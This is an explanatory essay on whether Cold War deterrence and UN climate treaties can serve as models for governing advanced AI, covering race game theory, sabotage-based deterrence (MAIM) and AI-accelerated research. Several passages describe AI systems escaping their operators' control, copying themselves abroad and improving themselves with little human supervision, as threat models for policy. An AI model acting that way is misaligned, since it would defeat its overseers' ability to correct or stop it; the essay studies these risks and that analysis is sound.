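# Nuclear Deterrence and Climate Treaties as Models for Governing AI Internationally

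## The Cold War and climate models, and how to test a comparison with AI

People who want an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually argue from precedent, and they often cite the Cold War and the United Nations climate treaties. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other but never fired them at each other, and from 1972 they signed treaties limiting the number of weapons. Under the climate treaties, nearly every state has promised to do something about greenhouse gases. As of December 2026, no binding United Nations treaty on advanced AI exists, so people mainly use these precedents to argue about what such a treaty could look like and whether states would keep it.

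### Deterrence, arms control and disarmament

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would harm the other side more than the action could benefit it. During the Cold War, both superpowers acquired a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces, such as those on submarines, that would survive a surprise attack and could still retaliate. Neither side could then gain by attacking first, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

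Mutual assured destruction (MAD) did not begin with a treaty. It arose in the 1960s, after the two powers had spent two decades building weapons against each other, and the treaties that steadied it came later. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each side agreed to keep its missile defences very small, because a working shield would have let its owner strike first without fearing retaliation. McNamara (2024), a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in 2023. The two countries can still destroy each other. McNamara adds that the deadlock made a deliberate clash less likely, but that a miscalculation or a mishap could have ended in annihilation.

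Treaties like these are arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons between rivals who remain rivals. Disarmament eliminates the weapons, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does for poison gas. The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, has elements of both. The two sides destroyed every ground-launched missile in a certain band of ranges but kept thousands of other warheads, so most people call it arms control. Proposals for AI divide in roughly the same way. A ceiling on the size of AI systems would resemble arms control, while a ban on building a certain kind of system would be closer to disarmament, though agreed before such systems exist.

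Non-proliferation, a separate branch of nuclear diplomacy, aims to keep countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. Its inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. States declare what nuclear material they hold and where, and the agency checks the declarations with inspections, sample analysis, video and satellite images, according to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies the company commissioned from outside experts. A breach can reach the UN Security Council. Many people who speak of a nuclear model for AI mean this inspectorate rather than MAD.

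### The climate treaties and free riding

The climate regime began with the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, in which states agreed on a goal and agreed to report their emissions, without binding themselves to specific cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets, but only for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, and China, as a developing country, had no target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party writes its own pledge instead of negotiating it with the others, who then review its progress. This design is called pledge and review. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which is separate from the treaties, has summarised the science for governments since 1988 but has no power over them.

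All this addresses a different problem from the one the superpowers had. A stable climate is a shared good that benefits every country, including those that did nothing to protect it. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and each cut in emissions costs the country making it 10 and brings a benefit of 30, spread evenly over all ten. A country that cuts alone pays 10 and gets back 3. If all ten cut, each pays 10 and receives 30, a net gain of 20. But a country that does nothing while the other nine cut gains 27. Economists call it free riding when a country enjoys the benefit of others' restraint without bearing the cost. Each country is tempted to do this even when all of them want the same outcome.

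Under MAD, by contrast, a country that was attacked could itself retaliate immediately and with devastating force. No country can respond to a neighbour's coal plant that way. A treaty that works in one of these situations may therefore do little in the other, so it matters a good deal which one AI resembles.

### The terms of the AI debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Where the frontier begins is a matter of choice, and lawmakers have mostly defined it by compute, the chips and computing work used to train or run a model, measured in operations. Microsoft compared the two main thresholds of 2024. The US government required developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵.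 (President Donald Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.) The collection also cautions that compute does not directly indicate dangerous abilities, and that the thresholds will need revising as developers learn to do more with less. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes replacing compute with test results. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he would call a model "Frontier-class" when it passes certain scores on a regularly updated set of tests.

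A training run is the computation that produces a model. Its output is the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025) explains that Google keeps the weights of its most powerful models private so that it can withdraw a model from public use if a danger turns up after release.

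Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Discussion of loss of control has moved from technical papers into diplomacy. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists humans losing control of AI systems among the risks they raised.

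People compare AI to both the Cold War and climate change because it resembles each in some ways. The rivalry between the United States and China, which lead the field, looks like the Cold War because each fears what the other would do with a decisive advantage. Other risks look more like climate change. A system that escaped its operators could harm countries that had no part in building it, and a developer who skips costly precautions saves money while others share the risk.

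### Who draws the comparisons

One of the best-known nuclear comparisons comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Their agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but only for projects above a threshold of capability or resources. It would leave smaller companies and open-source projects alone. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. They also suggested limiting how fast frontier capability could grow each year. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman again called for limits, this time on how intelligent superintelligence should get. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to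 agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase.

Hassabis has changed models over the years. Milmo (2023) reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* that in October 2023 he wanted to begin with a body similar to the IPCC. After that he hoped for an international AI safety laboratory similar to the physics centre CERN, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI. By July 2026 his template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. He left the international part for later, hoping that an American start would spur other countries towards shared standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on that idea by September, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

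US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote in September that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated a nuclear arms agreement to prevent a nuclear war, and that Trump and China's president Xi Jinping must do the same to keep AI under human control. He presumably means the INF Treaty. The parallel is loose. Reagan and Gorbachev bargained over missiles that both had already built and that inspectors could count, whereas Sanders asks for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which no company is publicly known to have built.

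Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, argues for the climate model in an essay that the online journal Pearls and Irritations published as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*. She proposes combining the flexible commitments of Paris with the verification used in nuclear treaties.

### Warning, forecast, template

These people are doing different things with their analogies, and an objection to one use often leaves the others standing.

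Sometimes the comparison is only a warning. *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons*, from CBS News (2026), makes such a comparison in its title. Hassabis's plea in 2023 to take AI as seriously as the climate crisis was another. A warning requires only that the stakes be similar, and some experts deny even that. McNamara reports the view that hard evidence for existential risk from AI is thin, and that the nuclear parallel draws attention away from more likely problems, such as AI malfunctioning inside national infrastructure. Even if the warning is right, it gives a government no guidance on whether to build an inspectorate, sign a treaty or threaten its rivals.

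Other comparisons are forecasts of how states will behave. In February 2025, just after the United States and Britain refused to sign the communiqué of an AI summit in Paris, a reporter asked Hassabis about international rules. "Just look at climate," he replied, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He said there seemed to be less cooperation, and that this "doesn't bode well". Sixteen months earlier he had recommended the IPCC as a model to copy. The two remarks are consistent, since the IPCC can be a good way to assemble science even if governments then do too little with it.

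Forecasts need similar incentives, and they can also be dangerous because leaders act on them. Great powers often describe AI as an arms race in which whoever lags will lose standing, and McNamara warns that this reasoning intensifies the competition and could push states into less safe practices. According to ABC News, Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States led China "by a lot" and meant to keep it that way, and that it "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. A forecaster who expected a race would count the speech as confirmation, but leaders may give such speeches partly because so many people have already told them they are in a race.

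The most demanding way to use a comparison is as a template, by claiming that an arrangement that worked for warheads or carbon would work for AI if states copied it. OpenAI's agency, Sanders's summit and Palacio's agreement are all templates. Similar stakes and incentives are not enough to support this claim, because the arrangement itself has to work.

### Testing a template by its conditions

Testing a template means picking out one mechanism, listing the conditions that made it work in its original setting, and checking whether AI meets each one. Differences between the technologies matter only if they affect one of these conditions. The fact that AI is not a bomb is often irrelevant. Inspections, for example, require something that inspectors can find and measure, but it need not be explosive. If AI fails a condition, the mechanism may still work, because states can sometimes build a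 substitute for what is missing.

AI Frontiers' commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) comes close to a worked example of such a test, naming three differences between AI and nuclear technology. First, AI has uses across the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Second, suppliers can withhold the plutonium or enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, but no AI input is as easy to withhold, though chips come closest. Third, the value of AI rises by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

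Of these, the point about inputs is plainly a condition. The commentary describes the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which fails if outsiders can get the goods elsewhere. Whether chips are scarce enough to play the role of uranium is a factual question, and the answer can change as Chinese manufacturers catch up. The breadth of AI's uses is a weaker point, since it makes control more expensive and less popular but doesn't show that control is impossible. As for value by degrees, the commentary itself accepts that superintelligence, the subject of OpenAI's proposal, might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. So the argument counts against controlling AI through its materials, but much less against, say, an arms-control treaty between two governments that already have the technology. The commentary prefers bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization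 as models, but that analogy has to pass the same test.

Even when used carefully, the method is limited because there was only one Cold War. Nobody can rerun it without submarines, or with five superpowers instead of two, to find out which conditions prevented nuclear war and how much was luck.

Taking one mechanism at a time fits the main conclusion of Microsoft's collection, which is that people should worry less about which institution AI governance ought to resemble and more about which functions it has to perform. The collection names four: monitoring and managing risks of global significance, setting common standards, building scientific consensus, and widening access to the technology. In its scheme, the IPCC builds consensus and the IAEA performs the other three functions. Someone who calls for "an IAEA for AI" could therefore mean inspectors, common rules, or help for poorer countries,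 and two people could endorse the phrase while wanting entirely different things. Microsoft is a large AI company that any such body would regulate, and a list of functions is easier for a company to accept than a single strong agency, but the phrase is ambiguous regardless of Microsoft's interests.

However, separating functions can go too far. The IAEA helped states with civilian nuclear power as part of what the collection calls a "bargain," in which they accepted safeguards in return. Negotiators who copied the inspections but left out the assistance would remove one of the reasons states tolerated inspections.

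## What mutual assured destruction required, and whether AI meets the conditions

Mutual assured destruction appeals to people who worry about AI because it did not depend on trust. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but still avoided attacking. If the same pressure worked on AI, the United States and China could restrain each other without first building trust.

### How the threat worked

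Deterrence holds when the loss from retaliation, multiplied by the probability of retaliation, is greater than the gain from attacking. If crushing a rival would be a gain of 50 for the attacker and losing its own cities would be a loss of 10,000, any chance of retaliation above 0.5% is enough to deter it. If the rival could respond only with an ordinary bombing campaign that did 100 in damage, the attacker would hold back only if it thought retaliation more likely than not.

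MAD could work even when retaliation was in doubt, because the potential losses were so large that even a small chance of them was enough to deter an attack. Nobody could be sure that an American president would destroy Moscow after losing New York, since by then it would save no one.

Keeping p and L high still took effort. Both sides needed weapons that could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. Each also had to know that it was vulnerable, because an arsenal can't deter an opponent who doesn't know about it. The threat of retaliation had to be believable, and the victim had to know who had attacked, which was fairly easy when a missile could be traced to its launch site. Finally, leaders on both sides had to value survival and keep control of their own forces.

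When these conditions hold, a country's size no longer matters much. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from invasion. Fearon compares the old kind of conflict between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares the nuclear kind to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the dispute.

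### Why the superpowers agreed to stay exposed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Even a modest shield could have encouraged a first strike. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a shield that can stop 100. Against an attack by all 1,000, the shield is nearly useless. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the shield can stop the 100 that remain. The attacker's loss from retaliation then drops to almost nothing, and the attack starts to look worthwhile.

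The other side can make the same calculation. In a crisis it would be tempted to launch early, before it lost its weapons, and in calmer times it would build more of them. The treaty limited defences, which removed one reason to do either.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Fearon thinks this withdrawal and Russian worries about American missile defence contributed to Russia's work on weapons that such defences cannot stop, such as Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

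### Near misses, and the argument about luck

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Reportedly, its captain wanted to fire it and Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds and registered it as five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar operators spotted a Norwegian research rocket, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

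No leader in these cases had calculated that an attack would be worthwhile. The condition p × L > G protects against a deliberate attack, but much less against an attack by someone who wrongly believes that the war has already begun.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war. He also warned that combining human fallibility with nuclear weapons indefinitely would destroy nations, a warning that the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* applies to AI. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held nearly the opposite view, that nuclear weapons make the consequences of war so obvious that even reckless leaders become careful. The near misses fit either account, because Petrov's and Arkhipov's restraint may have been luck or may have been the caution that Waltz would predict.

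The absence of nuclear war since the mid-1960s doesn't settle whether MAD is safe. If MAD had carried a 5% risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one for 60 years would have been under 5%, so the risk was probably lower. But at 1% a year, the chance would have been about 55%, so survival would not be surprising. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war within 300 years is about 95%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) therefore calls it a "statistical near-certainty" that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run.

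Anyone who wants to copy MAD for AI must therefore accept its accident rate or explain why the new version would be safer. There are reasons to expect more accidents. Petrov used the few minutes he had to question his warning system. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that military AI will leave commanders less time for judgment and may give them a ready-made menu of responses, which they will be inclined to trust under stress.

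### Testing the conditions on AI

A state that falls behind in AI can't count on its weaker models to hurt the leader after an attack, so any secure second strike has to come from its nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks these could still provide one. To escape retaliation, the leading state would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that found and destroyed submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost simultaneously. Such a strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together. A state that feared such a strike could add decoys, hide small nuclear devices in its rival's territory, or keep its missile submarines in a large lake, where the rival's navy could not follow.

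Other writers are less confident. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how AI might locate submarines from their wakes or tiny changes in water temperature, though it predicts that AI will also help submarines hide. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning about overconfidence, but it applies equally to predictions that the loser would be disarmed. Fearon's argument is strongest on the narrower point that the leader would have to bet its own cities on an untested plan. If the leader had 50 to gain from attacking and 10,000 to lose from retaliation, it should attack only if it were more than 99.5% sure of escaping retaliation.

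AI does worse on known vulnerability. Satellites could count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. Nuclear tests left radioactive debris, which a superintelligence would not, but even that evidence did not convince everyone. In 1949, weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive material from the first Soviet atomic test, yet according to the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials still did not believe that their monopoly was over.

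Retaliation also requires an identifiable act to respond to. A nuclear strike happens at a particular time and place, but a lead in AI may grow gradually through training runs, chip purchases and better software. Most of this is the work of companies that sell ordinary products, and no single step looks worth a war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba, and that either country might take such a risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would supply the missing response by threatening sabotage, though the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr objects that this inverts MAD.

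Attribution is also harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. A government may not notice that someone has stolen its model weights or entered its networks, let alone find out who did it. If an AI system escaped its operators and copied itself abroad, retaliating against the country that built it would not bring it back under control.

MAD also required rational leaders. Everyone in power during the Cold War had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, notes that MAD became somewhat stable only after long strategic thinking, diplomacy and contact between the two militaries. He thinks the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

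The largest difference between mutual assured destruction (MAD) and the loss of control over AI is the source of the destruction. Under MAD, a rival inflicts it on purpose and can choose not to. If a state lost control of an AI system, the technology itself would cause the destruction, and it would hit both that state and its rivals. In one way this is a better deterrent than a missile, because nobody has to carry out the threat, so it cannot be a bluff. But a state that holds back while its rival races gets no protection from its own restraint.

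### A race between two states

Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 20. If one races alone, it wins 100 and the other loses 50. If both race, each has an even chance of either result, which averages 25. But if anyone races, there is a probability r that the racers lose control, and then both states lose 1,000 in place of those payoffs. Each state can expect the following:

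| What happens | Expected payoff | r = 1% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| It races alone | 100 − 1,100r | 89 | 45 | −10 |
| It holds back alone | −50 − 950r | −59.5 | −97.5 | −145 |
| Both race | 25 − 1,025r | 14.75 | −26.25 | −77.5 |

If its rival races, a state does better by racing too, unless disaster is certain. It faces the same danger either way, but racing gives it a chance of winning. The advantage over holding back alone is 75 × (1 − r), where r is the probability of disaster.

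If its rival holds back, a state gets 20 by holding back too and 100 − 1,100r by racing, so holding back is better only if r is above 80/1,100, or about 7.3%. But both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race if r is above 5/1,025, or about 0.5%.

When r is between 0.5% and 7.3%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race, although both would be better off if neither did. At 5%, each expects to lose about 26, when mutual restraint would have given it 20. Above 7.3%, they are in a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is stable because neither state gains by breaking it, but a mutual race is stable too, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At 10%, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 69% chance that its rival will do the same. At 20%, a 30% chance is enough. Inspections could supply some of that confidence, but below 7.3% they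 would not help on their own, because a state that knew its rival was holding back would still race.

Nobody knows r, so governments act on their beliefs about it. Suppose one government puts r at 5% and the other at 10%. The first races regardless. If the second knows this, it races too, even though it estimates that it is giving up a gain of 20 for a loss of 77.5. The more optimistic government's estimate therefore leads both to race.

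Experts disagree about which side of the 7.3% threshold the world is on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These are not estimates of r, because the questions did not assume that states would race, and the threshold itself would change with different payoffs. But a disagreement this large could leave two governments playing different games, each sure that it has read the situation correctly.

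### Is it a trap?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It grants the main assumption of people who want the United States to race, that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper argues, a rival has grounds to attack the project before it finishes. It adds that such a sudden advantage requires the system's abilities to grow extremely fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it, and that the few people in charge of the winning system could overpower their own country's institutions. In the example, whatever makes the prize larger than 100 also makes r larger and adds new drawbacks to winning.

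They give each state a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. Their argument requires a lone racer to get 2 and a lone cooperator 0. Their table swaps these two values, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the other state did and contradict their text. With the corrected values, neither state would want to break a working agreement, because its payoff would fall from 10 to 2.

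This is a good argument against racing for a decisive advantage, but it does not establish which game the states are in. Katzke and Futerman think a "non-negligible probability" of disaster is enough to make both states prefer restraint. In the example above, a 5% chance of losing 1,000 is not negligible, yet racing is still the better reply to restraint. The danger has to be large compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to expect that it is, but take no position on how likely loss of control is. They also expect an American government to race if it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control.

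Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave the question open but derive the general condition under which a state does better by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Let A be the payoff from reaching AGI first, B the payoff from reaching it second, and c the loss both states suffer if either one races. If both are equally cautious, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, its chance rises to 1 − x and the other's falls to x. A state does better by racing against a cautious rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, if A − B is 150 and x is 10%, racing raises a state's expected payoff by 60 before the shared loss is subtracted, so that loss has to be above 60 before restraint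 can hold.

The analysis also considers states that choose repeatedly. Repetition ordinarily helps cooperation, because a state that cheats this year can expect punishment next year. But the race ends when AGI arrives, leaving no later round for punishment. Cooperation therefore holds up best when AGI looks distant and slower development brings large benefits in the meantime, and it becomes harder to maintain as AGI seems closer.

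All of this assumes that a second racer adds no danger, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if it did. In the earlier example, one racer creates a 10% risk. If a second racer raised the risk above about 17%, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses therefore still has some chance of coming first, and of doing so safely. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states, with everything going to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, racing is the best choice in their model if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states face a trust dilemma. Above that, a state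 should pause whatever its rival does. A state that is well ahead is freer to pause, while the one behind is more tempted to cut corners to catch up.

### Would a lead last?

The size of the prize depends on whether the loser can catch up. If a lead is temporary, a lone racer might gain only 40 and its rival lose only 10. A mutual race is then worth 15 on average, less than the 20 from mutual restraint, even if there is no danger. The level of danger at which restraint becomes the best reply to restraint also falls, from 7.3% to about 1.9%.

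So far, leads in AI have been short. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from Chinese companies and trail the strongest public American models by some months. Brundage argues that other states "will not be far behind", with computing power as their main limit, because AI companies are far from able to keep a capable foreign government from stealing their work. Katzke and Futerman add that if progress is gradual, rivals will see a decisive lead coming and can copy or disrupt it. A short lead also may not be worth much. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

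The best reason to doubt that this will continue is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the work of an independent group that spent 11 weeks examining the company. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it observed no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

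The effect of a speed-up on a company's lead depends on whether its follower speeds up too. If a company is six months ahead and doubles its pace while its follower does not, after a year it will be ahead by 18 months of progress at the old rate. With a speed-up of 1.4, it will be ahead by about 11. If the follower also doubles its pace, the lead remains six months of progress at the old rate, but the follower can cover that distance in three months. METR studied one company and did not measure how fast Chinese developers are accelerating, so its figures don't show which case applies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. A company that expected to keep its lead regardless would have less reason to worry about that.

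On present evidence a permanent lead looks unlikely, though less so than a year ago, and governments may act on the possibility anyway. In 2026 Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If both governments act accordingly, the United States must choose how to respond to Chinese restraint, and beliefs about r matter most in that choice. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A state that expects a lasting monopoly has accepted neither, and would have little reason to let its rival monitor its progress. If it expects its lead to be brief, it has more to gain from an arrangement that warns each side of what the other is building.

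## Deterring a race by threatening to sabotage it

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence can try to sabotage the rival's project instead of racing or holding back. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on this option in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and this expectation may deter it from trying.

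### Why a state would sabotage its rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin with the state that is behind in the race. If its rival builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, the state is in danger along with everyone else. If the rival keeps control, it can develop new weapons and defences faster than anyone can respond, an advantage Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. Both outcomes threaten the state's survival, so it has a reason to act before the project succeeds.

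In a race, a government's best choice depended on how likely it thought loss of control was. That estimate matters much less when governments can threaten sabotage, because a government has a motive to stop a rival's project whether it puts the risk at 1% and fears domination or puts it at 50% and fears disaster.

They worry most about a bid that relies on an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists people. They argue that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It is also a likely way to lose control of AI, because people would supervise very little of the work.

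Hendrycks and Khoja think states have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project as well as the motive. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come through a fragile supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

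The threatened response escalates from espionage to covert sabotage that spoils a training run, and then to physical attacks on data centres. The earlier steps are meant to warn the rival before anyone resorts to physical attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose measures to make this kind of deterrence less dangerous. Governments would tell each other in advance what they would do and why. They would site data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them heavily. Leaving data centres exposed resembles the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which each superpower left its cities exposed. Governments would also let each other see enough of what the data centres were doing, eventually through agreed inspections, to prevent attacks on those only running chatbots. A minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable versions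 need inspections and enforcement.

Whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation is unclear, as Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In a comment under their article, a defender of the MAIM paper granted that it could have been clearer, and distinguished the two. The forecast is that large AI projects are vulnerable and that rivals have reasons to exploit this. The recommendation is that states should preserve the vulnerability even if technology starts to remove it, for instance by keeping their computing power in a few large sites when they could spread it out.

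### Would the threat deter anyone?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, raised several objections, the most basic being that the threat isn't credible. Mazarr restated this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. And a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could use it to block the attack.

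Hendrycks and Khoja answer with the list of weak points above. This is a good answer to the claim that sabotage is impossible, because a saboteur who wants to delay one enormous training run doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets. It is a weaker answer if the aim is to stop a determined country for good, since, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, the victim could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere.

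Rehman and colleagues also argue that even a credible threat might fail, because giving up the project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged. As an invented example, suppose a state gets a payoff of 20 by staying out of the race and 100 by reaching superintelligence first, and ignore the danger of losing control. If sabotage would leave it with the same 20, it should race even when sabotage is 99% likely to succeed, because it has nothing to lose by trying. If sabotage would also ruin its ordinary AI industry and leave it with 0, the chance of successful sabotage has to be above 80% to deter it, compared with a 0.5% chance of retaliation in the earlier example of MAD.

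Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also want to tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all a recursion. This is the better part of their reply, because a state that can keep its ordinary AI business loses less by complying. If complying is worth 60 instead of 20, a 40% chance of ending up with 0 is enough to deter it, down from 80%. Even 40% is a demanding standard for a covert operation against a major power.

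The next objection is that there is no clear threshold for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a threshold, and add that deterrence can work without a precise redline (an action that a state has said will bring a response). American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

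They are right that a redline can be vague. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas a company could reach a recursion gradually. The evaluator METR has tentatively found that AI help already accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests how gradual the approach might be. If AI does 60% of a company's research this year and 80% next year, it isn't clear when a rival should act. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem," in which each step is too small to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that governments keep discussing what they find unacceptable as the technology changes. This could reduce the uncertainty if the two governments are on good enough terms to talk.

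Rehman and colleagues conclude that mutual threats of sabotage would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side studying the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that an attack based on bad intelligence is a real danger, but they attribute it to the race, since a government that feared its rival's superintelligence would be tempted to strike even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is fair, but it leaves open the harder question of whether governments would be more or less likely to act on a false alarm after years of preparing sabotage and announcing when they would use it.

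### Retaliation, attribution and the saboteur's own risk

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and apply each to MAIM. They find four missing: a clear redline, a visible attack, an identifiable attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They doubt the other three: that the means of retaliation would survive, that retaliation would succeed, and that the weapons would stay under their owner's control.

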